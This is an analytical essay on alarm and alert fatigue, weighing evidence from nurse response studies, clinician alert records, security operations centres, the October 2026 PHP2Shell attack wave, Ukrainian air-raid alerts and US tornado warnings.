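Published figures also change their meaning as one paper cites another. Lu and colleagues cite 85 to 99 per cent as the share of alarms that need no intervention, while *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, gives the same range for alarms that are false or clinically insignificant. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a similar range, 86 to 99.5 per cent, for false alarms alone. The same has happened to the number of alarms a nurse handles. The 2020 review gives 150 to 400 per patient during a nurse's time on duty, others give that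 range per patient per day, and Likos and Tanrıkulu give it per shift. Depending on the definition, a nurse with two patients on an eight-hour shift could face anywhere from 100 to 800 alarms.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) classified alarms as valid or actionable instead of true or false. An alarm was valid if it correctly reported the patient's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In the children's intensive care unit studied, 75.6 per cent of 1,014 alarms were valid and 12.9 per cent were actionable. The share of false alarms was therefore 24 per cent if "false" means invalid, and 87 per cent if it means nonactionable. The gap was widest for heart-rate alarms, of which 95 per cent were valid and 1 per cent actionable. More accurate sensors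 would hardly have reduced the number of heart-rate alarms, because nearly all of them were already correct.

### Do more alarms slow nurses down?

Bonafide and his colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital, using up to six cameras in each patient's room. They timed how long a nurse took to come to the room, or look in through a door or window, when an alarm that might be critical sounded and no clinician was there. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

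| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response time | Ward: modelled response time | Ward: time to answer half the alarms | Ward: time to answer three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The last two columns show that the slowdown on the ward was uneven. After 80 or more useless alarms, the nurses still answered half of the new ones within about eight minutes, but they left a quarter for nearly an hour or longer. This looks more like nurses choosing which alarms to answer quickly than like general weariness, although only 58 alarms came after 80 or more useless ones.

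The researchers had too few nurses and patients to adjust for anything else. They also sought out patients with many alarms. Such a patient might be sicker, which keeps the nurse busy, or might be a restless toddler she has already checked four times. Either could slow her next response even without alarm fatigue. Bonafide and his colleagues said their result was consistent with alarm fatigue and needed a larger study.

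They did that study themselves, on one unit of the same hospital, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. This time they could adjust for other influences, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The median response, after adjustment, took 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports what did make a difference:

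| Faster response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child is on the complex care service | 5.3 | Child is not | 11.1 |
| Child's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | They had not | 10.7 |
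| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

The second study deserves more weight because it was larger and could separate the effect of alarms from the effect of workload. It is good evidence that two hours of frequent alarms don't make a nurse slower to answer the next one, but it doesn't rule out a decline over years. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the others, which could reflect long-term fatigue among experienced nurses or their better judgment about which alarms can wait. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses also got a little slower with each hour of their shift. That fits ordinary tiredness as well as it fits the fading attention that Mackworth saw in the laboratory.

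Bonafide's explanation is that nurses use rules of thumb to guess whether an alarm means that a child is in danger. They seem to guess well. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the second study were actionable, about one in 235, and the nurses answered those in under a minute on average. But 50 alarms are too few to rule out occasional failures. If nurses failed to respond to one dangerous alarm in every hundred, a sample of 50 would still show no failures about 60 per cent of the time.

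Nurses sorted alarms in much the same way in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) used about 2,400 hours of video of ten infants. The study covered only critical alarms, the highest category, which the monitors sent to handheld devices that the nurses carried. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26 per cent of these alarms. This is less worrying than it sounds, because half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less. Nurses were more likely to come if the alarm lasted longer or was for a slow heartbeat, and they came faster for unstable infants than for chronically ill ones.

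So a slow response is not necessarily a bad one. To show harm, a researcher would have to find patients for whom the response was too slow, and such cases are so rare that hospitals mostly learn about them from investigations after a death.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

Doctors also get alerts on their screens when they prescribe a drug that may interact with another or open the record of a patient due for a vaccine. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss so many of these alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at community health centres in and around New York.

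One possible explanation was desensitization, which is close to habituation. If this were the cause, clinicians would accept a new reminder most often when it first appeared and less often over the following months. Ancker and her colleagues followed six new reminders, and only one showed this pattern. It was for flu vaccine, which more patients say they have already had as the season goes on. The other explanation was overload, meaning too much information, much of it useless, and too little attention to sort through it. The evidence for overload was much stronger. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, someone who accepts 20 per cent of reminders at three per visit would accept about 10 per cent at five. Acceptance fell another 10 per cent with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that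 repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

The number of patients clinicians saw did not affect how often they dismissed reminders, but the number of alerts per visit did, as did how often alerts repeated what they already knew. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88 per cent of its repeats, compared with 52 per cent when they had accepted it. The effect of repeats could reflect learned distrust as easily as fatigue, since a clinician who had a good reason to decline a reminder once will probably still have it next time.

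The evidence against desensitization is weaker than the evidence for overload. Six reminders are few, and the clinicians were already getting more than 4,000 a year. Even a new reminder could look like the thousands before it, so the clinicians may have tuned out the format long before the study began. Ancker and her colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. The drug alerts are weak evidence either way, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them, which left hardly any room for a further fall.

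Dismissing an alert is often the right decision. Ancker's group measured how clinicians responded to alerts but not whether patients came to harm, so they could not tell which dismissals were mistakes.

### What the questionnaires measure

Questionnaires are much more common than timing nurses on video, probably because video timing is slow and expensive. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 70 nurses at a university hospital in Munich who completed the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire, one of the more carefully developed questionnaires. Their average score was 17.7 out of 36, which the paper describes as moderate to high. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month in intensive care averaged 18.1 and those who worked fewer averaged 16.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

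If alarms cause fatigue, nurses who hear more of them should be more fatigued. This result is weak evidence against that, because only nine of the nurses compared worked eight days or fewer. With a group that small, the results are compatible with the busier nurses scoring anywhere from about two points lower to six points higher. Six points would be a big difference, and the study could easily have missed it.

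A larger problem is that none of the questionnaire's nine items measures how quickly the nurse herself responds. Five are about how alarms affect her, such as by giving her headaches or breaking her concentration. The other four are mostly about the ward, and the item that added most to the Munich scores was about whether the ward regularly updates its instructions on handling alarms. These four items are not very consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.53 where 0.70 is the usual minimum. The total score had a correlation of 0.52 with the nurses' own ratings of their fatigue from 0 to 100, which shows some agreement between two ways of asking the same person how she feels.

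The wider literature has the same weakness. Bråberg and colleagues included studies regardless of their quality, and nurses reported most of the listed effects themselves. In one study, 93 per cent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In the survey by Ali and Alharbi, nurses who estimated that less than 30 per cent of alarms were non-actionable had an average fatigue score of 27.6, compared with 35.4 for those who estimated more than 70 per cent. Non-actionable alarms may have caused the fatigue, but fatigued nurses may also give higher estimates of how many alarms are non-actionable.

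Researchers could easily give nurses a questionnaire, film them, and check whether those with high scores respond more slowly. Joshi's group had both questionnaire and behavioural data from the same unit, but the questionnaires were anonymous, so they could not match a nurse's answers to her behaviour. The available comparisons give mixed results. Most of the Dutch nurses called critical alarms clinically relevant, yet only 23 per cent said they went straight to the room, which is consistent with what the cameras recorded. But many said they responded faster when parents were present, while the nurses filmed in Philadelphia were almost twice as slow when family was in the room. These were different hospitals, and a nurse in Philadelphia may have counted on the family to call her if something was wrong.

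Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) argue in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* that alert fatigue is a state of mind, which behavioural measures such as override rates and response times cannot capture. They interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many said that they recognized familiar alerts at a glance, cancelled them and often did not feel fatigued. Others felt fatigued because they made the effort to work out what each alert meant. On a questionnaire about fatigue, the careful doctors could therefore look worse than those who cancelled alerts at a glance.

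That is a good reason to measure both how staff feel and how quickly they respond to alarms. A hospital should ask staff how they feel if it is worried about them, but it needs the response times if it is worried about missed alarms.

### Familiar dangers and no opponent

Studies in hospitals provide strong evidence that many alarms are useless and that nurses respond to them selectively. The evidence is much weaker on whether exposure to alarms itself makes nurses less responsive. Their selectivity seems to work most of the time, but under conditions that security teams and others who watch for new threats do not have.

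Nurses are looking for dangers they already know. A lethal heart rhythm has its own alarm and a response that staff have practised, and the Philadelphia nurses came in 1.2 minutes. Nurses also consider how ill the child is and whether an earlier alarm was serious, and they learned to use those clues from the same kinds of emergency. Nobody has that experience with a novel event, which may set off a minor alarm that staff have learned to leave for later, or no alarm at all. The hospital studies therefore probably overstate how well people would pick out something new from a stream of false alarms.

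Unlike an illness, an attacker also tries to go unnoticed. Nurses respond more slowly when a child's family is visiting, but that doesn't make the child's heart any more likely to fail then. An attacker can find out which alerts a security team dismisses and make an intrusion look like one of them, or set off false alarms for a week beforehand, as a burglar does in the old security lore Axelsson recounts. Suppose that staff respond at once only to the most worrying tenth of their alarms. On a ward, that tenth would include most of the real emergencies, but an attacker who knew the rule would make sure the intrusion fell in the other nine tenths.

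## What do constant AI-driven attacks do to security teams?

Constant attacks can lead a security team to miss alerts, exhaust its staff, or create more work than the staff can do. Only the first of these can be alarm fatigue, and teams also miss alerts for other reasons. People often use "alert fatigue" for all three, partly because one team can have all three problems in the same week, and partly because much of the writing on alert fatigue comes from companies that sell software for handling alerts.

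### One alert, from detection to closure

Security operations centres rarely let outsiders study their records, but the one that guards the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois did. Nine people there watch over thousands of machines. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million of the centre's network alerts from 2018 to 2022, and its reports on successful attacks, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*

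In one of those attacks, at 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account that had no password. Detection, the first step, partly failed. Monitoring software raises an alert when network traffic matches one of its rules, but no rule matched the break-in itself. The first alert came two minutes later, when the intruder used the server to scan 250 machines elsewhere. Another 1,100 alerts followed. A less conspicuous intruder might have gone unnoticed, and network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in those years.

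Detection can get worse when a team tries to reduce its workload. To limit the number of alerts, the software at Illinois reported a scan of many machines as a single alert that didn't list the machines. Yang and colleagues had to identify the targets from connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years.

In the later part of the study, the centre received about 25,000 alerts a day, and an automatic system dealt with 45 per cent of them. That left almost 13,800 a day for nine people to triage, which means deciding whether each alert deserves a closer look. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 287 people on eight-hour shifts, so the team had to dismiss most of them in bulk or ignore them.

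The database server should have stood out even so. It raised 1,100 alerts in a few hours, while the average machine raised 0.14 every four hours. An analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off at 7:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert. Fatigue could explain the delay, but so could the time of day. The centre never closes, but it has fewer people at night. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during the day, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

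Investigating an attack means working out what happened and how far it spread. About two-thirds of the attacks at Illinois needed more than one analyst, and the average investigation took 53 days. Much of the work is finding out what a machine is for, who owns it and whether anyone has changed it lately. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on interviews with 21 people at seven security centres, mostly in the UK. One described a flood of strange traffic that even the network engineers at the neighbouring desks could not explain. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the security team. Another said that analysts without the right clearance never see diagrams of the government networks they guard.

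Finally, the analyst closes the alert or escalates it to someone more senior. An analyst who is little affected by a missed attack has a reason to close alerts unread, but analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks can have the opposite incentive. Staff at these firms told Alahmadi and colleagues that they feared not reporting something to a customer, because they might look incompetent or have to pay a fine. So they report a great deal, which leaves the customer's staff to deal with the false alarms.

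### What analysts mean by "false positive"

One lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99 per cent of the team's alarms were false positives, and that the team still had to look at them. When the researchers asked what people meant, they found that most of these alarms were what the interviewees called "benign triggers", where the software had correctly detected what it was looking for but there was a legitimate reason for it. For example, many companies knowingly run old versions of Java with security holes, and each one sets off an alert. One customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also a command that attackers use to delete data from a database. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts could not turn the rule off because they needed it to detect real attacks.

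A benign trigger is the equivalent of the hospital alarm that correctly reports a patient's heart rate and gives the nurse nothing to do. Yang and colleagues counted them at Illinois for a period of about a year and a half:

| Reason for the alert | Number of alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
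| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Precision was about one in 13,000 if only successful attacks count as true alarms, and more than one in four if failed attacks count too. These figures come from a single research centre with an unusually open network, but the researchers had nothing to sell and compared the alerts with reports on real break-ins. The unknown category may include unnoticed attacks.

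The figure of one in 13,000 overstates how hard the job is, because one attack can raise many alerts and an analyst needs to notice only one of them. The attack on the database server raised 1,101. If the total of 1,114 includes these, as the dates suggest, all the other successful attacks in the period raised only 13 combined. In that case, analysts had a very good chance of spotting the database attack but almost no chance of spotting the others, however alert they were.

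Benign triggers may also explain why studies disagree about whether false alarms bother analysts. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 security centre workers, who did not consider false positives a significant problem. But in a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi's team, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. An analyst who knows that an alert about old Java is correct may not blame the tool, but still has to close the alert.

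The interviews suggest that analysts distrust some alarms much more than others. They respected alarms from rules they had written for their own network, but had little respect for commercial tools that did not show why they had raised an alert. This fits experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which students kept checking alarms that were usually false as long as they had a quick way to do so.

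In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had two groups judge alarms in a simulated version of the job. For one group, 50 per cent of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86 per cent were. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught, but the group with more false alarms took 40 per cent longer, and its precision (the share of alarms it judged real that were real) was 47 per cent lower.

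The second group's lower precision does not necessarily mean its judgment was worse. Suppose someone recognizes 80 per cent of true alarms and mistakes 20 per cent of false ones for true. Their precision is 80 per cent when half the alarms are true, but 39 per cent when only 14 per cent are. So the experiment shows that false alarms waste time, but not that they make people miss attacks, at least over the length of the experiment.

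There seem to be no studies of security analysts equivalent to the Philadelphia video studies of nurses. Some researchers also define alert fatigue in a way that makes it impossible to test. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of research on sorting alerts, alert fatigue emerges when any one of several quantities, including the false positive rate, exceeds what a site tolerates. By that definition, a centre whose software produces too many false positives has alert fatigue even if its analysts examine every alert with care.

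### Was alarm fatigue to blame at Target?

The best-known example of alert fatigue in computer security is the 2013 theft of customers' credit card data from Target, a US retailer. According to press accounts summarized by Alahmadi and colleagues, Target had bought a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye months earlier. The system detected the thieves' malware and raised a high-risk alarm. Target's security staff in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that function off. Many security teams do the same because they worry that an automatic response to a false alarm will interrupt the business.

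Later accounts often give fatigue as the reason. Splunk's *Preventing Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* describes the alerts as lost among a large number of others. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper that proposes using AI agents to sort alerts, cites the breach as an example of "drowning in noise". Alahmadi and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the security team might have been sceptical of the alarm.

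Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. The company's account doesn't mention a flood of alarms. Earlier false alarms may have led the team to make the wrong decision, but the team may also have had too little information or misjudged what it saw.

Fatigue is a plausible explanation for what happened at Target, but people inferred it afterwards, when they already knew which alarm had mattered. To show that fatigue was the cause, an investigator would need to know how many alarms the Bangalore team escalated each week, how many were real, and whether the Minneapolis team had been spending less time on each one. The retellings include none of this information. The system was also only a few months old, so the staff had little time to get used to its alarms, although they might have learned to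 distrust older tools.

The database attack at Illinois would be just as easy to misread. If the intruder had stolen something valuable, people would naturally write that the centre ignored 1,101 alerts for three and a half hours, and most readers would conclude that its analysts were tired of alerts.

### How analysts burn out

Burnout in security teams does not always come from too many alerts. *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (Sundaramurthy, Bardas et al., 2015), based on six months of fieldwork in a corporate security centre, blamed it on how companies manage their analysts. *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch et al., 2017) drew on four years of fieldwork in five centres, two at universities and three at companies. An anthropologist trained five computer science students to observe their co-workers, and the students took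 jobs in the centres.

The researchers had expected urgent investigations but mostly found boredom. Their first fieldworker burned out within weeks, though he evidently wasn't overloaded. He handled about 15 malware incidents a day and spent around ten minutes searching logs for each, so this part of his job took only two or three hours a day.

Sundaramurthy and colleagues explain burnout as a vicious cycle. Managers do not give inexperienced analysts access to sensitive systems, so the analysts cannot investigate much. They follow the written procedure and escalate anything difficult, so they learn little and their managers still have no reason to trust them with more. Managers also have to justify the centre's budget, and the easiest thing to show their superiors is the number of alerts that analysts have closed. The researchers describe a composite analyst who started out wanting to investigate,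 repeatedly found he had no access, and ended up closing whatever was easy.

This cycle could weaken the response to new kinds of attack even if there were no false alarms. Written procedures cover attacks that someone has already seen, and the fieldworkers found that phishers changed their techniques almost every week. Sundaramurthy and colleagues argue that analysts stuck in repetitive work catch the easy attacks and miss the sophisticated ones. They did not count missed attacks, so this claim rests on the observations of people who did the job.

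When burned-out analysts quit, their replacements arrive without alarm fatigue but also without the knowledge that makes alerts easy to judge. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that a customer's network went quiet every Friday, which caught the team out until they realized the customer kept different working hours. A new analyst would have to learn this again, so high turnover may lead to more missed attacks.

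### Figures from companies that sell the remedy

Most statistics about security alerts come from companies that sell products for dealing with them. A company that sells software for reducing false positives benefits from a high estimate of false positives, and it usually chooses the survey questions, the respondents and the results it publishes.

Many of these figures are hard to trace or compare. *How to Solve the Problem of Alert Fatigue* (Yadav, 2025), a blog post by a marketing executive at a security company, says teams ignore "up to 62%" of alerts and attributes the figure to unnamed studies. Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained* cites a report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia in which 46% of alerts were false positives, and concludes that nearly half of an analyst's workload has no value. That doesn't follow, because false alerts may take less time than real ones. If an analyst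 can close a false alert in ten seconds and needs an hour for a real one, false alerts could make up 46% of her queue but take less than 1% of her time.

The 46 per cent figure and the 99 per cent that Alahmadi's analyst gave may well describe the same kind of queue, despite the gap between them. As with hospital alarms, the share depends on what people count as false, and respondents will each use their own definition unless the survey provides one.

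Surveys about staff have a different weakness, because they collect opinions about causes. In a 2022 cloud security report that Security Magazine summarized, 62 per cent of respondents said that alert fatigue had contributed to turnover, but they were giving their opinion about why other people had left, and the question had already suggested a reason. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* covers another survey, in which hundreds of security staff blamed false positives for burnout and missed threats. Vectra, which sells threat detection, ran that survey, and one of its vice presidents interpreted the results for the article.

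A survey can be useful even when a vendor is involved. Cyentia's *Voice of the Analyst Study* had a software company as a partner, but it explains how it found its 160 respondents. Just over half belonged to security teams that took part as a whole, which reduces the risk that only unhappy people answered. One in four respondents were dissatisfied with their jobs, and about one in three were looking for new ones. Those rates are high, but the workforce looks less desperate here than in most advertising.

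Almost all the figures on the events of October 2026 come from firms that sell help to hacking victims, so figures that go against those firms' interests deserve more trust.

### Black October

On 21 October 2026, the PHP Foundation released emergency patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, were more than a decade old. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could see a way to exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to use them to attack websites.

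The decision not to fix the bugs in 2024 resembles an analyst's decision to close an alert as harmless. Both can be reasonable at the time. As AI makes it easier to turn a harmless-looking bug into an attack, more of these decisions will become outdated, and a team that has closed thousands of alerts has no practical way to reconsider them all.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell vulnerability to 17 October, four days before the patches. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Yet on 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan told reporters that they had seen none succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to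 exploit’, BSI says*). The BSI, the German agency, had expected attackers to move much faster.

Nearly every PHP2Shell alert that week came from a real attempt to break in, but alerts on patched servers called for no action. Yang and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale at Illinois in early 2022, when scans for Log4j, another new flaw, caused some of the centre's biggest peaks in alerts. A new kind of attack therefore triggers many unimportant alerts with the same name as the few that matter.

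Security teams also had to deal with false reports about the attack method itself. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), Samantha Lewis of the security company Armadin said her team spent days sorting through hundreds of purported exploits, many of which did not work. They could not dismiss them all, because some might work. Constantin reports that another company's researchers built a working exploit in less than a day.

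On 21 October, CISA had seen no successful use of the flaws. Five days later, according to *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026), it added them to its list of actively exploited flaws and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. A team that had relaxed after the first assessment would have done so too early.

PHP2Shell was part of what security staff began to call Black October, a month of break-ins that many of them attributed to AI tools. Troy Bettencourt, who leads investigations of hacked companies at Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that cases one consultant could once handle now needed five to 20 people. At that rate, a firm with 100 consultants could go from handling 100 investigations at a time to between five and 20, even if attacks didn't increase and its staff stayed just as attentive.

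### More attacks, or more serious ones?

Reuters asked 16 companies that investigate, prevent or insure against break-ins how October had compared with other months. Most reported steep increases, many of them between 30 and 100 per cent. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, gives figures for individual firms:

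| Firm | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
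| Huntress | Incidents flat | October 2025 |

The reported increase in breaches grew as the news spread. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, opens by reporting that breaches have doubled since last year, the top of the range Reuters gave.

Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said the company turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as it had from January to June. He did not give the number, which could be small for both periods. One hacked company that had decided to pay a ransom found that the criminals were too busy to accept the payment.

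Counts like these can overstate or understate the number of attacks. A victim that calls five firms before one accepts the case adds five requests to the total, so the fivefold rise in calls from regular customers that GuidePoint Security reported doesn't necessarily mean five times as many break-ins. A firm that is full can't take more cases, so its incident count stops rising even if attacks increase. None of the counts measure how many attackers used AI, and estimates of that rest mostly on investigators' judgment.

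The Sophos and Huntress reports are the most informative because neither firm reported a surge, though doing so would have helped sell its services. Sophos had no more incidents than a year before but billed 23 per cent more hours, which supports Bettencourt's point that each case takes more work.

At Rapid7, minor intrusions rose sharply while the number of severe ones stayed level. If 20 of every 100 incidents had been severe in October 2025, then 20 of 141, or 14 per cent, would be severe a year later. Staff would have to work through more cases to reach each severe one, and they would have slightly more reason to assume that the next case was minor. A rise in volume could therefore lead to alarm fatigue even if the danger from severe attacks stayed about the same, although Rapid7 has not reported that its staff responded any less well.

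The danger can grow even if the number of severe incidents stays level, because the count gives every severe incident the same weight. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on the day that Sygnia was turning companies away, and that theft counts as one incident. Minor intrusions can also become severe if nobody has time to deal with them, and that might take more than a month to show up.

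Black October is therefore good evidence that some firms ran out of capacity. There is also some evidence of exhaustion, though it is mostly quotations from people in the middle of a very bad month. Palo Alto's staff were tired and worried that AI would take their jobs. The head of security at the software company Ivanti slept less than usual that week, even though the company had little exposure to the PHP flaws. Accounts of the month do not include the data that would show alarm fatigue, such as whether analysts dismissed real alerts more often in October than in August.

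By December, the industry was asking whether it had overreacted. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether it had been a "real emergency" or "mass hysteria". Whittaker had concluded at the end of October that a wave of mass hacks was largely averted, but the week would have been just as quiet if the flaws had been too hard for most attackers to exploit. What happened to unpatched servers would help distinguish the two explanations, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. If attackers broke into most of those, the warnings and patches worked. If attackers mostly left them alone or failed to get in, the danger was smaller than it seemed. A company that patched everything on the first night and saw no break-in cannot tell from its own experience which is true.

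## Do people stop heeding public warnings that never end?

Public warnings are a good test of alarm fatigue because millions of people receive them, sometimes for years, and the danger is real. Researchers can also study a whole country's response to sirens through phone locations, casualty records and surveys, while most security teams' records are closed to them. But someone who believes a warning may still have nowhere to go, a problem nurses seldom have.

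In the small town of Carnation, Washington, a siren that warns of a dam failure has gone off by mistake several times. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would feel a rush of panic, then wait to find out whether it was real. She thought waiting was probably the wrong decision, but she no longer trusted the siren. Her account describes the cry-wolf effect, but it is a prediction of her own behaviour, and people often get such predictions wrong.

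### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian government worked with private companies on a phone app that sounds an alarm to warn of possible air attacks. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) matched 3,256 of these alerts, from mid-March to the end of September, with location data from about 17 million phones, about 60 per cent of those in the country. They measured how far phones moved each minute, from ten minutes before each alert to 30 minutes after. Movement was steady before the alert and jumped as soon as it went out, which suggests that people were hurrying to shelter.

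The jump was much smaller from July to September than in the spring. That doesn't necessarily mean people were ignoring the alerts, so the researchers tested other explanations. People might have found shelter closer by, such as a cellar in their own building. However, altitude data showed that phones moved lower after alerts in the first two months, as people went underground, but barely did by the later stages. People might instead have stayed at home and followed the "rule of two walls", which means standing where at least two walls separate you from the outside. But the response fell just as much among people who were away from home or travelling.

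The response fell about equally whether the same area had recently had many or few false alerts, so learning that alerts were often false doesn't seem to explain the decline. Time spent under alert did make a difference. In the spring, people who had recently spent many hours under alert responded like everyone else, but later in the year they responded less.

Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue caused most of the decline. Their study is some of the best evidence for alarm fatigue because it records what a large population did in real danger. However, their test for false alarms may miss some of what people learned, because it counted an alert as true if an attack followed in the area it covered. Someone in a region of a million people could live through a hundred true alerts without a missile landing on her street, and correctly learn that any one alert was very unlikely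 to kill her. The median alert lasted an hour, so with three a day she would have to spend an eighth of her time in a shelter. The longest alert, in Luhansk, lasted 183 days, too long for anyone to stay in a shelter.

Two other results suggest that people were still weighing the danger and had not simply stopped noticing the alarm. People whose phones were 275 kilometres farther from the front line responded about half as strongly, even though the threshold for an alert was the same within each region. On days when the government also warned the whole country of credible intelligence about an attack, the response was about 50 per cent larger than usual for that stage of the war.

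To estimate the effect on casualties, the researchers calculated how much movement after an alert had reduced them early in the war. They estimated that if nobody had moved, there would have been 1,617 more civilian casualties, equal to 45 per cent of the number that occurred. If people had taken some shelter without being prompted, there would have been 1,269 more, or 35 per cent. These figures imply about 3,600 actual casualties, so the alerts prevented between a quarter and a third of those that would otherwise have occurred.

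If people had kept responding as they did in the spring, roughly 290 to 540 casualties, or 8 to 15 per cent of the actual total, would not have occurred. This assumes that running for shelter protected people as well in September as in March. The researchers adjusted for changes in how deadly attacks were, but the estimate is still much less certain than the drop in movement. Even at the upper end, fatigue led to far fewer deaths than the alerts prevented.

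A weaker response to later warnings can also mean that the earlier ones worked. A study of evacuation texts, summarized in The Living Library's *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS*, found that phone connections fell 80 per cent within 90 minutes of the first alerts, and that later messages had less effect. By then, most people willing and able to leave had probably gone. This doesn't explain the Ukrainian figures, because people there came back out after each all-clear.

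### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning forecasters confirm no tornado in the area and period the warning covered. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether false alarms make people less likely to take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share, roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly bad one, increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. The analysis adjusted for the strength of the tornado, how common tornadoes were in the area, and how much notice people had.

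In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that the actual share of false warnings in a county made no detectable difference to whether people there reported acting on a past warning. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to five years of local warning records. On average, about 87 per cent of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false, and for three in ten respondents all of them had been, but respondents put the figure at about 39 per cent.

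People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Lim and colleagues found this puzzling, but people who have taken shelter unnecessarily may be more likely to remember the false alarm. Most respondents also said they felt relieved when a warning turned out to be false, and 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to the next one.

The two studies can differ because they measure different things. Casualty records include people who died, whom surveys miss, but they show behaviour only indirectly. Surveys ask about behaviour directly, but people may misremember. Lim and colleagues also counted both collecting supplies and going to a safe place as taking action, so their measure doesn't show how many people took shelter.

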